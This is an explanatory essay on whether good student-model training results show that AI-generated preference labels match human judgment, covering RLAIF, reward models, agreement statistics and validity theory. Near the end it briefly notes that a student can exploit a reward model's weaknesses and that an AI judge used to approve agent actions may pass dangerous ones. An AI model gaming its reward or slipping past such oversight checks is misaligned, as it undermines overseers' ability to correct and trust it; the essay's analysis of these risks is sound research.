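# Do Good Training Results Show That AI-Generated Labels Match Human Judgment?

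## How machine-made labels are produced, used and compared with human ones

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further using judgments of its answers, in a stage called post-training. At first, people did most of the judging. Annotators read two answers to the same question and marked the better one, and training moved the model towards the kind of answers they preferred. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, another language model marks the better answer. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, RLAIF became the default after some early debate about whether it worked.

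The machine's labels may not match the judgments people would have made. Developers can check by asking people, but often they instead train a model on the labels and treat a high score as a sign that the labels were good.

Inferring from good training results that AI-generated labels match human judgment involves three roles. The labeller is the model that produces the labels, the student is the model that trains on them, and the evaluator is the person, model or fixed test that scores the student afterwards. One model can fill two of these roles.

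### One pair, from label to win rate

PRISM is a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take their running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from it. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A preference label records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It doesn't record whether the person liked the right name, the caution or the extra length.

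In RLAIF, the same pair would go to an AI labeller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The prompt begins with instructions, which can be one line asking which summary is better or a page defining coherence, accuracy and coverage. The source text and the two candidates, numbered 1 and 2, come next, and the prompt ends where the answer should go. In some versions, the labeller writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers then take the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

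The order in which two summaries appear can bias an AI labeller's choice between them. When Lee and colleagues swapped the summaries and ran the prompt again, their largest labeller chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so on 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which moves a preference based only on position towards 50/50.

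The labels then usually train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. It learns through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of comparisons. The loss on each pair is:

loss = −log σ( r(better response) − r(worse response) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between the two scores determines the probability the reward model gives the recorded choice, and the loss is large when that probability is small. If the preferred response scores two points above the other, the recorded choice gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, because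 it depends only on the gaps. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of only about 0.4, where σ equals 0.6.

This formula treats every label as correct and has no term that represents a human. If a labeller reversed the South African pair, the pair would push training in the opposite direction.

The next step is to train the student, also called the policy in reinforcement learning. It normally starts as an SFT model, which has learned to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning. The student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting far from the SFT model keeps the student from producing strange text that scores well but reads badly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It uses the loss above but replaces r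 with a measure of how much more probable the student makes a response than the starting model did.

Finally, an evaluator compares the student with a baseline, usually the SFT model. Both answer fresh prompts, and the evaluator picks the better answer to each. The student's win rate is its share of the picks, so 50% means the two are level. The evaluator can be human, as in Lee and colleagues' study, or a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The South African pair may be one of tens of thousands used in training, and the win rate is a single number calculated from answers to other questions.

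### Scores and explanations as supervision

Machine-made supervision can take forms other than pairs. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats a judge as a function that takes in one or more candidates and returns scores, a ranking or a selection, and it includes both training and evaluation among the judge's uses. Scores are convenient as rewards when a program can't check the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code.

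The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The criteria include listing exactly five distinct artifacts, which can be checked almost mechanically, and using language that stimulates curiosity, which is a matter of taste.

Models can write the rubrics too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as the combined weight of the desirable criteria a response is judged to meet and the pitfalls it is judged to avoid, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A response that meets a criterion with weight 5,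 misses one with weight 3 and avoids a pitfall with weight 2 gets a reward of 7/10.

Human judgment could enter twice, once in choosing the criteria and once in deciding whether a response meets them, and a model may have taken over both decisions. The second decision can affect training results. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small student model with five different judges and found that its scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

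Written explanations are a more unusual kind of label. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks show a labeller the passages on which a neuron is most active and ask for a short description of what activates it. They then score the description using a simulator, a model that predicts the neuron's activity from the description alone. A student model can also learn to produce explanations, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The human standard is less clear here than for summaries or chat, because nobody can tell what a neuron does just by looking at it.

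### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often the labeller's verdict on an item matches the human one. For preference pairs, researchers round the soft label to a plain choice, score 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and take the average. Rounding discards the strength of the preference, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99, although the reward model learns quite different gaps from them. On summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues measured 78.0% agreement for their largest labeller and 62.7% for their smallest. They kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, so these figures describe the clearer cases.

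Raw percentages flatter, since two parties who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. For balanced binary labels, where each option wins about half the time, c is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2p − 1. So 78% raw agreement is a kappa of 0.56, and 62.7% is about 0.25. One labeller's kappa is more than twice the other's, although their raw agreement differs by only about 15 percentage points.

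The correction for chance agreement is larger when most labels fall in one category. If a person and an AI labeller each call 90% of responses harmless, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero.

Measured agreement also depends on whose answer counts as the human label. Suppose each annotator gives the answer most people would give 80% of the time, and departs from it independently of the others. A labeller that always gave the popular answer would match a single annotator on 80% of items and the majority vote of three annotators on about 90%, even though its labels were the same in both cases. Disagreement among people therefore limits the agreement any labeller can show, and the limit changes with the number of annotators.

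One fair way to compare a model's labels with human ones is to give a person the same test. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did this with 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four annotators for the values it expressed. It measured the distance between each annotator's ratings and the average of the others', which came to 1.07 points. The model's labels were 0.95 points from the consensus. A safer reading of this result is that the model is closer to the average than a typical individual is, not that it is better than people at human judgment. A labeller with no quirks of its own has an advantage in matching an average.

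*TaP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for preference labels on 300 prompts. Agreement was almost 80% between people, up to 90.33% between people and models, and more than 90% in every comparison between models. The high agreement between models is a reason for caution about using panels of them. Models with shared tendencies will agree whether or not people would, so a second model's label adds less information than a second person's.

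Measured agreement also depends on which items are compared. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four human annotators relabelled 100 pairs. The model labellers had been unanimous on half of the pairs and had split two to one on the rest. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched the machine label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. The researchers discarded split pairs before training, so the 77.4% is the relevant figure for the training labels, but it covers only pairs easy enough for the models to be unanimous and the annotators to reach a consensus.

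The measured agreement between human and machine labels can depend on how matches are counted. To check the judge used in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, one annotator compared 100 pairs of outputs and could call a pair "equally good". The annotator and the judge gave exactly the same verdict on 64 pairs and picked opposite winners on only 3. Partial credit for near misses raised the agreement from 64% to 81.25%.

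### Averages that conceal a failing category

Labellers with the same rate of agreement with humans can have different effects on a model trained on their labels, depending on whether their errors are random or follow a pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared a language model grader with a human majority on 299 responses, each marked for whether it agreed with the user inappropriately. The majority found 131 cases. The grader found all 131, plus 24 that the majority had cleared. Agreement was high, at 92% with a kappa of about 0.84, but every error was a response wrongly marked as inappropriate. A model trained to avoid this grader's mark would therefore also learn to avoid some agreement that people consider proper.

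Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used an automated judge to sort more than two million model responses by what they did. The categories included complying, refusing, asking for clarification, "safe help" (withholding the unsafe part of a request while offering a harmless alternative) and "source isolation" (treating quoted text as material, not as instructions). One human rater, who did not see the judge's labels, then sorted 105 of the responses.

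| Human label | Responses | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 (92%) |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 (19%) |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |
| All | 105 | 72 (69%) |

The overall kappa is 0.564. Chance agreement is lower with this many categories, about 28% here, so 69% raw agreement gives the same kappa as 78% on balanced pairs. By that measure, the safety judge is as good as the best labeller of Reddit summaries. Its raw agreement is 86% when safe help is excluded. It mislabelled more than four in five of the safe help responses, calling 15 compliance, six refusal and one clarification. If a developer used such labels to train a student model not to comply with dangerous requests, the training would also discourage the careful partial answers that the developer presumably wants.

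There was only one rater, who was not always right. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements with AI assistance. Seven of the 22 safe-help misses showed no visible refusal or limit, so the judge's label of compliance was defensible. Three more depended on the original request, which neither the rater nor the judge had seen. In the other twelve, the rater's label fits the written definition, so even on a generous count the judge missed well over half of the real cases. The rater's four source-isolation labels did not fit the definition. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

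Checking the judge's consistency would not have exposed the problem. Its labels under three differently worded prompts agreed with one another at a mean kappa of 0.747, well above the judge's agreement with the rater. All three sets of labels came from the same model, so they could share the same errors.

### Why developers look at the student's score instead

Checks like these require people, whose labels cost more than a machine's. Lee and colleagues estimate that a preference label costs $0.06 from GPT-4, at 2023 prices and with both orders included, and $0.67 from a human annotation service. Lambert gives a wider gap, with a human preference costing $1 to $10 or more and a machine one less than a cent. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The data arrives in weekly batches,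 and the early batches are the most likely to be discarded. Many new teams don't use human data at all.

Some developers combine machine and human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its machine labellers similar human-labelled pairs as worked examples before they judged each new pair, and used a human-labelled validation set as a sanity check after every round. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over AI feedback, that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while machine-made data has little noise but more bias. If that is right, the main concern with machine labels is systematic error, because a model trained on the labels can learn it.

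The student's score, by contrast, takes little extra work to obtain, because the developer was going to train and test the student anyway. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relies mainly on such scores. Its labeller is a probe, a small classifier that assigns preference labels based on a language model's internal activity. The researchers assessed the method mainly by the win rates of the resulting students, with a language model as judge. Four human annotators were also used for 250 comparisons, but they rated the students' responses, not the probe's labels. With IPO, a relative of DPO, the student trained on probe labels beat one trained on the full set of 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, it lost to its counterpart, so the win rates give conflicting indications of how good the same labelling method is.

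Sometimes people supply the criteria and models do the grading. For *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated an average of about seven criteria per prompt, and a Gemini model's score against them served as the reward. The number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Scores from a second judge, which graded fresh responses, changed in the same direction, but the comparison was inconclusive because both the responses and the judge had changed.

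Lee and colleagues write that a reward model's usefulness ultimately shows in how people evaluate the policy it trains. This seems right, but usefulness is different from agreement with human judgment, and inferring agreement from usefulness needs an argument.

The price of human labels also doesn't rule out checking agreement directly. Relabelling 300 random pairs would cost $3,000 even at $10 each, and would measure an overall agreement of 80% to within about five points. Measuring agreement for each category is more expensive because it takes many more labels. With only 27 safe-help responses, the judge's true match rate could be anywhere between roughly 8% and 37%, and it may take thousands of responses to find a few dozen examples of a rare category. A developer who wanted a precise figure for every category would again have to buy human labels in bulk.

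## The argument from good training results to good labels

Researchers sometimes use training results to assess labels without much discussion of why that should work. *MENTOR* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning in simulated tasks, compared labels from people with labels from a script. The labels differed 10% to 20% of the time, but models learned at similar rates from either set, and the researchers concluded that scripted labels might be able to replace human ones in other experiments. *RankJudge* (2026), which presents a way to generate conversations for testing judges, reports a fine-tuning experiment and a human audit as cross-checks on its synthetic labels.

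A good student does make good labels somewhat more likely. But to conclude that the labels agree with human judgment, one has to assume quite a lot. In full, the argument is:

1. The student learned from what the labels say.
2. Labels that agree more with people produce measurably better students.
3. The evaluation measures human judgment independently of the labeller.
4. Nothing else explains the score.

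Therefore, the labels agree with human judgment.

Under premise 2, agreement with human judgment leads to a good student. The conclusion depends on the reverse inference, from a good student to agreement, which is justified only if premise 4 rules out the other ways of getting a good student.

Premise 1 fails if the verdicts made no difference. Suppose a model much stronger than the student wrote both responses in every pair, and the student learned by imitating whichever response the labeller preferred. The student would improve even if the labeller had chosen at random.

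Premise 2 fails if better agreement doesn't raise the score, perhaps because training averages out the labeller's mistakes or because the test is too easy. The evidence is mixed. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports better students from better reward models, while Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation.

Premise 3 fails if the evaluator shares the labeller's tastes, which can also happen when both are people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same group of annotators who supplied its training labels. A good score would show that the model had learned to match those annotators' judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

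Premise 4 fails if the student differs from the baseline in some other way that affects the score. The developer may have trained it for longer or on better prompts, or may have trained ten students and reported the best.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The claim that labels agree with human judgment is ambiguous. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists several measures that researchers use for a judge's alignment with people, including correlation with human ratings, agreement on pairwise comparisons and similar rankings of whole systems. Training labels may match people's labels item by item, rank outputs as people do on average, or be useful for training, and any of these can be true while another is false.

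A labeller can rank two systems correctly while mislabelling many of the individual comparisons. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of prompts, and a labeller agrees with them on 70% of prompts, with the same error rate whichever system they prefer. It will prefer A on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), which is enough to put A first over a few thousand prompts.

A labeller can also agree with people on most prompts and still rank the two options wrongly overall. Suppose people prefer A on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and the labeller agrees with them on 950 (95%), but all 50 of its errors favour B. It will choose A on only 470 prompts and so rank B first.

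A ranking may not show which kind of error the labeller makes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges ranked nine systems from 4,000 comparisons. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges ordered two pairs differently from the human votes, two ordered six differently, and one ordered 15 differently. All five results were within the range expected if each judge's errors were random. The paper notes that the errors may still not have been random, because a ranking of nine systems isn't enough to tell.

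Scores can also agree with human judgment on average and still be poor for training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores in the dataset. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts every model had answered well. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

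Training on preferences depends on the weaker of these correlations, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Landesberg didn't train a student, so the effect on training is an inference. GPT-5 had given both responses the same score in about two-thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

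The hardest case is a labeller that is useful but often disagrees with people. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), fifty people compared each pair of movements by a simulated walking figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. A program labelled the same pairs by choosing the movement that earned more of the task's built-in reward. The researchers then trained students on each set of labels and scored them on a scale where 1 matches the performance of a student trained directly on the built-in reward.

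| Task | Program's label matched the human majority | Score from human labels | Score from program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The scores are closest on running, where the labels matched least. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that strong agreement isn't necessary for similar performance. This is probably true, but the running result is weaker support for it than it looks. The students had trained for only 20,000 steps, and running takes longer to learn than standing even with the built-in reward, so the scores may be close partly because neither student could run yet. Some of the mismatches may also be ties, which people often declared and the program never did. Premise 3 also fails here, because the built-in reward was used both to produce the program's labels and to evaluate the students, though if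 anything that should have favoured the program's labels.

### How much a good score should change one's mind

A good score is evidence of agreement only to the extent that it would have been less likely with worse labels. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(score given high agreement) / P(score given low agreement)

Multiplying the odds of high agreement before seeing the score by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

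Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a labeller is equally likely to agree with people on 80% of pairs or on 65%. The developer trains a student on its labels, and the student beats the SFT model in at least 60% of comparisons. If a student would do this well 75% of the time with the better labels and 50% of the time with the worse ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. Even odds then become 3 to 2, and the probability of 80% agreement rises from 50% to 60%.

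The premises matter because they affect the two probabilities. If the evaluator shares the labeller's preferences, a student trained on poor labels will also tend to score well. Raising the probability of a good score with poor labels from 50% to 70% cuts the ratio to 1.07, and the probability of high agreement then rises only to 52%. If the student would have improved equally with any labels, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence of high agreement.

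Several good results can be stronger evidence than one. Six independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 11, which would raise the probability from 50% to 92%. But six students scored by the same judge don't give independent results, because anything that inflates one score may inflate the others. Their six results together could be only slightly stronger evidence than one result.

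Asking people to relabel a sample gives much stronger evidence. Suppose they relabel 300 random pairs and match the labeller on 240. That result is about 11 million times more probable if the true agreement is 80% than if it is 65%. The training figures above are made up, and a careful experiment could give a ratio much higher than 1.5, but it would have to be enormously higher to match the evidence from $3,000 worth of human labels.

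### Why a poor score doesn't show disagreement

With the same invented numbers, if the student misses the 60% mark, the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, and the probability of high agreement falls from 50% to 33%. A miss is therefore some evidence of disagreement, but a student can do badly for several reasons even when its labels are good.

Agreement depends only on which response gets the higher score, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the student is likely to write, the student has little to learn from, even if the order is perfect. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove a lower bound on the time a student needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3),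 where V is the reward variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

The researchers also tested this, using an existing reward model to stand in for human preferences. They made a copy that ranked all responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. The copy was therefore 100% accurate, with a reward variance of 0.11. Five other reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the student's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 on the same overall scale. Students trained with the copy improved more slowly, as judged by the original model, than students trained with less accurate reward models. The copy's students could overtake the others in a longer run, because students trained on inaccurate rewards stop improving sooner and can get worse.

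Training results also depend on the choice of student. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from one student to another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the student came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts. In either case, a developer could wrongly blame the labels for the poor result.

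Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when they validated tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the quality in question, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. Similarly, when a student model performs worse than expected, the labels may not match human judgment, better labels may not produce better students in that setting, or something may have gone wrong in training.

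### What psychologists learned about validating tests

Cronbach and Meehl distinguish several kinds of validity, of which concurrent validity applies when one measure is to replace another. For example, a school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give both to the same pupils and compare the scores. Similarly, a study of whether AI labels can replace human labels would have people label the same items as the AI and compare the labels.

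Construct validity is for tests of qualities that have no accepted measure, such as proneness to anxiety. The researcher has to derive predictions from a theory of the quality and check whether they are correct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to social class, career aims and values, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

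The argument from training results is indirect because it relies on a theory about how labels affect training to predict a good student model, and that theory needs as much defence as the labels do. This seems a roundabout way to study whether the labels agree with human judgment when people can label the items themselves.

The human labels may be flawed, though. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the human judgments researchers use to validate AI judges may not be valid, since there is little consensus on what counts as human judgment or how to collect it. Cronbach and Meehl also accept that a test can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched how hot things felt. They now trust a thermometer over their own skin, partly because it gives regular results, such as similar melting points for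 samples of the same material. A labeller could perhaps become more trustworthy than its annotators in the same way. That would be a reason to prefer its labels, but it wouldn't show that they agree with people's.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add two requirements that apply quite directly to labels. The first is convergent validity, which means that independent methods of measuring the same thing agree. Independence is a matter of degree, and agreement between very similar methods, such as one judge scoring a student highly under two different prompts, shows only reliability. The results converge if the judge, a group of people and a test of whether users completed their tasks all favour the student.

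Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding part of a test of general mental alertness, so the test did not measure a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, so that a researcher can see whether scores depend more on the quality or on the method.

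For preference labels, an obvious second quality to measure is surface form, such as length and layout. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only surface form. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots' answers. The voters weren't necessarily judging by surface form, since good answers may also be longer or better laid out. But a labeller could match 67% of the votes in this set without understanding the answers.

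Chen and colleagues also made small edits to scientific claims and checked whether seven judges responded correctly. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim go further beyond its evidence, for example by removing a hedge or extending it to more situations. Human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. At comparable settings, the judges' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Judges like these would do well on consistency tests, but training a student on their labels would do little to reduce its overclaiming.

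### Does agreement matter if the student is good?

A developer could answer that none of this matters. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may still use a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. Preference labels are likewise a means to an end, since users deal with the student and never see the labels. If a broad range of people with no connection to the labeller find that the student serves them well, the labels have served their purpose, and discovering later that annotators would have reversed a third of them wouldn't make the student any worse.

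Requiring AI labels to match human ones could even do harm. Annotators get tired and make mistakes, and a labeller that matched them perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Razin and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a developer who always chose the most accurate reward model would sometimes get a worse student.

This objection seems right for a single student model that people have tested thoroughly on the work it will do. In that case, the developer doesn't need to claim that the labels agree with human judgment. But developers often want to rely on the labels for more than training that one model.

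Developers may want to reuse the labels. *MENTOR* draws a conclusion about other experiments, and developers who share a dataset expect other people to train other models on it. Success in training one model is limited evidence of success in training another, as the mismatches in *RewardBench 2* suggest. Developers may also use the labels as an answer key for testing reward models. A reward model that gets an item right is then marked wrong wherever people would have reversed the label, even if the labels were useful in training.

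Agreement also matters when the evaluation covers less than the deployment. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about counsellors, who must predict how people will behave in situations that no one has studied, and so need to know what a test measures as well as what it has predicted so far. Suppose 2% of the evaluation prompts call for safe help, the category in which Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge missed 22 of 27 cases. If a student trained on such labels loses every comparison on those prompts instead of half of them, its overall win rate falls by one percentage point. The developer might not notice, but the problem would show up in a deployment where many users ask risky questions. Training can make such gaps worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) warns that a student can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain.

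Finally, the labels may replace human oversight. A company might have a judge approve or block an AI agent's actions, and cite the good student trained on the same judge's labels as evidence that the judge's verdicts can be trusted. But the student's score is an average over other items, and here each verdict has consequences. The judge could still approve a dangerous action that a person would have stopped, even if many people like the student.

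## Experiments that measured label agreement and training results together

Premise 2 is that labels that agree more with people produce measurably better students. To test it, researchers need at least two sets of labels that agree with people at different rates, a student trained on each set, and as few other differences as possible. Five studies come close to this, though people evaluated the students in only one of them.

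### Two labellers 15 points apart

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments at Google in 2023 with PaLM 2 models, which are now old. The student was always PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version they used. On each of three tasks, they trained one student on the human labels in an existing dataset and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest version. Human raters then ranked the students' answers, with three raters for each set. On the harmless dialogue task, the raters instead marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe.

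| Task | AI labels matched human labels | Score from human labels | Score from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 76% | 88% |

The scores for summaries and helpful dialogue are win rates against the SFT model. The score for harmless dialogue is the share of answers that raters called harmless, which was 64% for the SFT model.

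The human labels match themselves by definition, so each row compares 100% agreement with the AI labels' 69% to 78%. The AI labels' agreement was 22 points lower on summaries and 31 points lower on helpful dialogue, but the students trained on them did not differ measurably from those trained on human labels. In harmless dialogue, the AI labels produced the better student.

On held-out summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the response people preferred 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The gap was widest in helpful dialogue, at 76.0% against 67.8%, but the two students had almost the same win rates there.

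Besides comparing AI labels with human ones, Lee and colleagues compared two AI labellers on summaries. They replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS, whose labels matched people's only 62.7% of the time, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The new reward model predicted human preferences with 66.4% accuracy. The student still beat the SFT model in 68% of comparisons, only three points below the student trained on PaLM 2 L's labels.

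The p-value for that three-point difference was 0.07, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two students were equal. This is weak evidence of a difference, and length may explain the gap. The trained students wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and raters tend to favour longer ones. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then using it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. Both students' win rates fell to 59%. The correction is imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge, because it assumes the regression captures how length affects preference.

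For each student, the researchers chose the best of four saved versions, using a language model judge and their own reading of about a dozen examples. This selection could hide some of the harm done by worse labels, which is another reason to be careful about the near tie.

How the student used the labeller seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of labeller. In a further experiment, PaLM 2 XS scored the student's summaries from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. This student beat the SFT model in 74% of comparisons, or 65% after the length correction. It also beat the student trained on the same labeller's preference labels in 60%, or 56% after correction. The labeller's 62.7% agreement was measured on its preference labels, not on these scores. Still, a developer who saw only the win rates of 68%, 71% and 74% would probably guess that the 74% came from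 the best labeller.

### What a 70% win rate would tell a developer

The likelihood ratio can be applied to these results. Suppose a developer has a set of labels from one of the two labellers but doesn't know which. The developer trains a student, and it beats the SFT model in 70% of comparisons. Take 71% and 68% as the expected win rates for the two labellers, and assume that measured win rates vary around them in a normal curve with a standard error of 2 points. Then:

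LR = exp(−(70 − 71)² / (2 × 2²)) / exp(−(70 − 68)² / (2 × 2²)) ≈ 1.5

The result is about 1.5 times as likely with the labeller that had 78.0% agreement as with the other, which would raise the probability of that labeller from 50% to 59%. Even a win rate of exactly 71% would be only 3 times as likely with that labeller. After the length correction, both expected win rates are 59%, so the student's score is no evidence for either labeller.

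The standard error of two points is an assumption. The p-value of 0.07 implies about 1.2 points, which would make the first ratio about 3 to 1, but this allows only for variation in the ratings. The same recipe, with the same labeller and prompt, won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model in Lee and colleagues' main evaluation and 67% in another. Two points therefore seems reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

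The developer could instead ask people to relabel some of the pairs. If the labels did come from the better labeller, relabelling about seven pairs would on average give as much evidence as the 70% win rate. Training a model and having people rate thousands of answers is therefore a very inefficient way to learn about agreement.

### A small gain in agreement with a larger effect

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports premise 2. They had PaLM 2 L label the summaries with two prompts. The basic prompt asked which summary was better, and its labels matched people's 76.1% of the time. The detailed prompt defined a good summary and asked for reasoning first, and its labels matched 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the student trained on the detailed prompt's labels to the one trained on the basic prompt's labels in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after the length correction.

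The detailed prompt raised agreement by 1.9 points over the basic prompt, and its student beat the SFT model four points more often. The larger labeller raised agreement by 15.3 points, but its student's win rate against the SFT model rose by only three. It is hard to attribute these improvements to agreement, because the larger gain in agreement should then have had the larger effect.

The reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels had an accuracy of 77.9% on human preferences, against 74.2% for the detailed prompt's, even though the detailed prompt's labels agreed with human judgment more often. A developer who chose between the prompts by reward model accuracy would have picked the basic one and got the worse student. The difference may be partly due to the test items, since the researchers measured label agreement only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident.

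The 1.9 points may also be partly luck, because the detailed prompt had the highest agreement of the eleven tried on summaries, and the highest of eleven noisy measurements is usually a bit too high. The prompts may also have differed in which pairs they got right or how confident their labels were, not just in how often they matched people. Lee and colleagues say that a comparison of two students isn't conclusive.

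### Results that changed during training

The labeller in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment was a program that applied a hand-written reward to a simulated walking figure, not a language model. The study therefore tests whether agreement matters in training, but provides little evidence about the kinds of mistakes language models make.

The first-round scores came from a short training run. They were closest on running, even though the labels matched least there. The researchers also ran the experiment at full length, with ten rounds of labels and 500,000 training steps. In each round, they collected human votes on 200 pairs and used 100 of them for training. The last round came at step 190,000, and after that the students kept training on the reward model they already had.

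| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Program's labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Program's labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A score of 1 again means matching a student trained directly on the built-in reward. By the end of training, the scores from human and machine labels differed by 0.35 on the standing task. Someone who stopped at step 190,000 would have concluded that the two kinds of labels were interchangeable.

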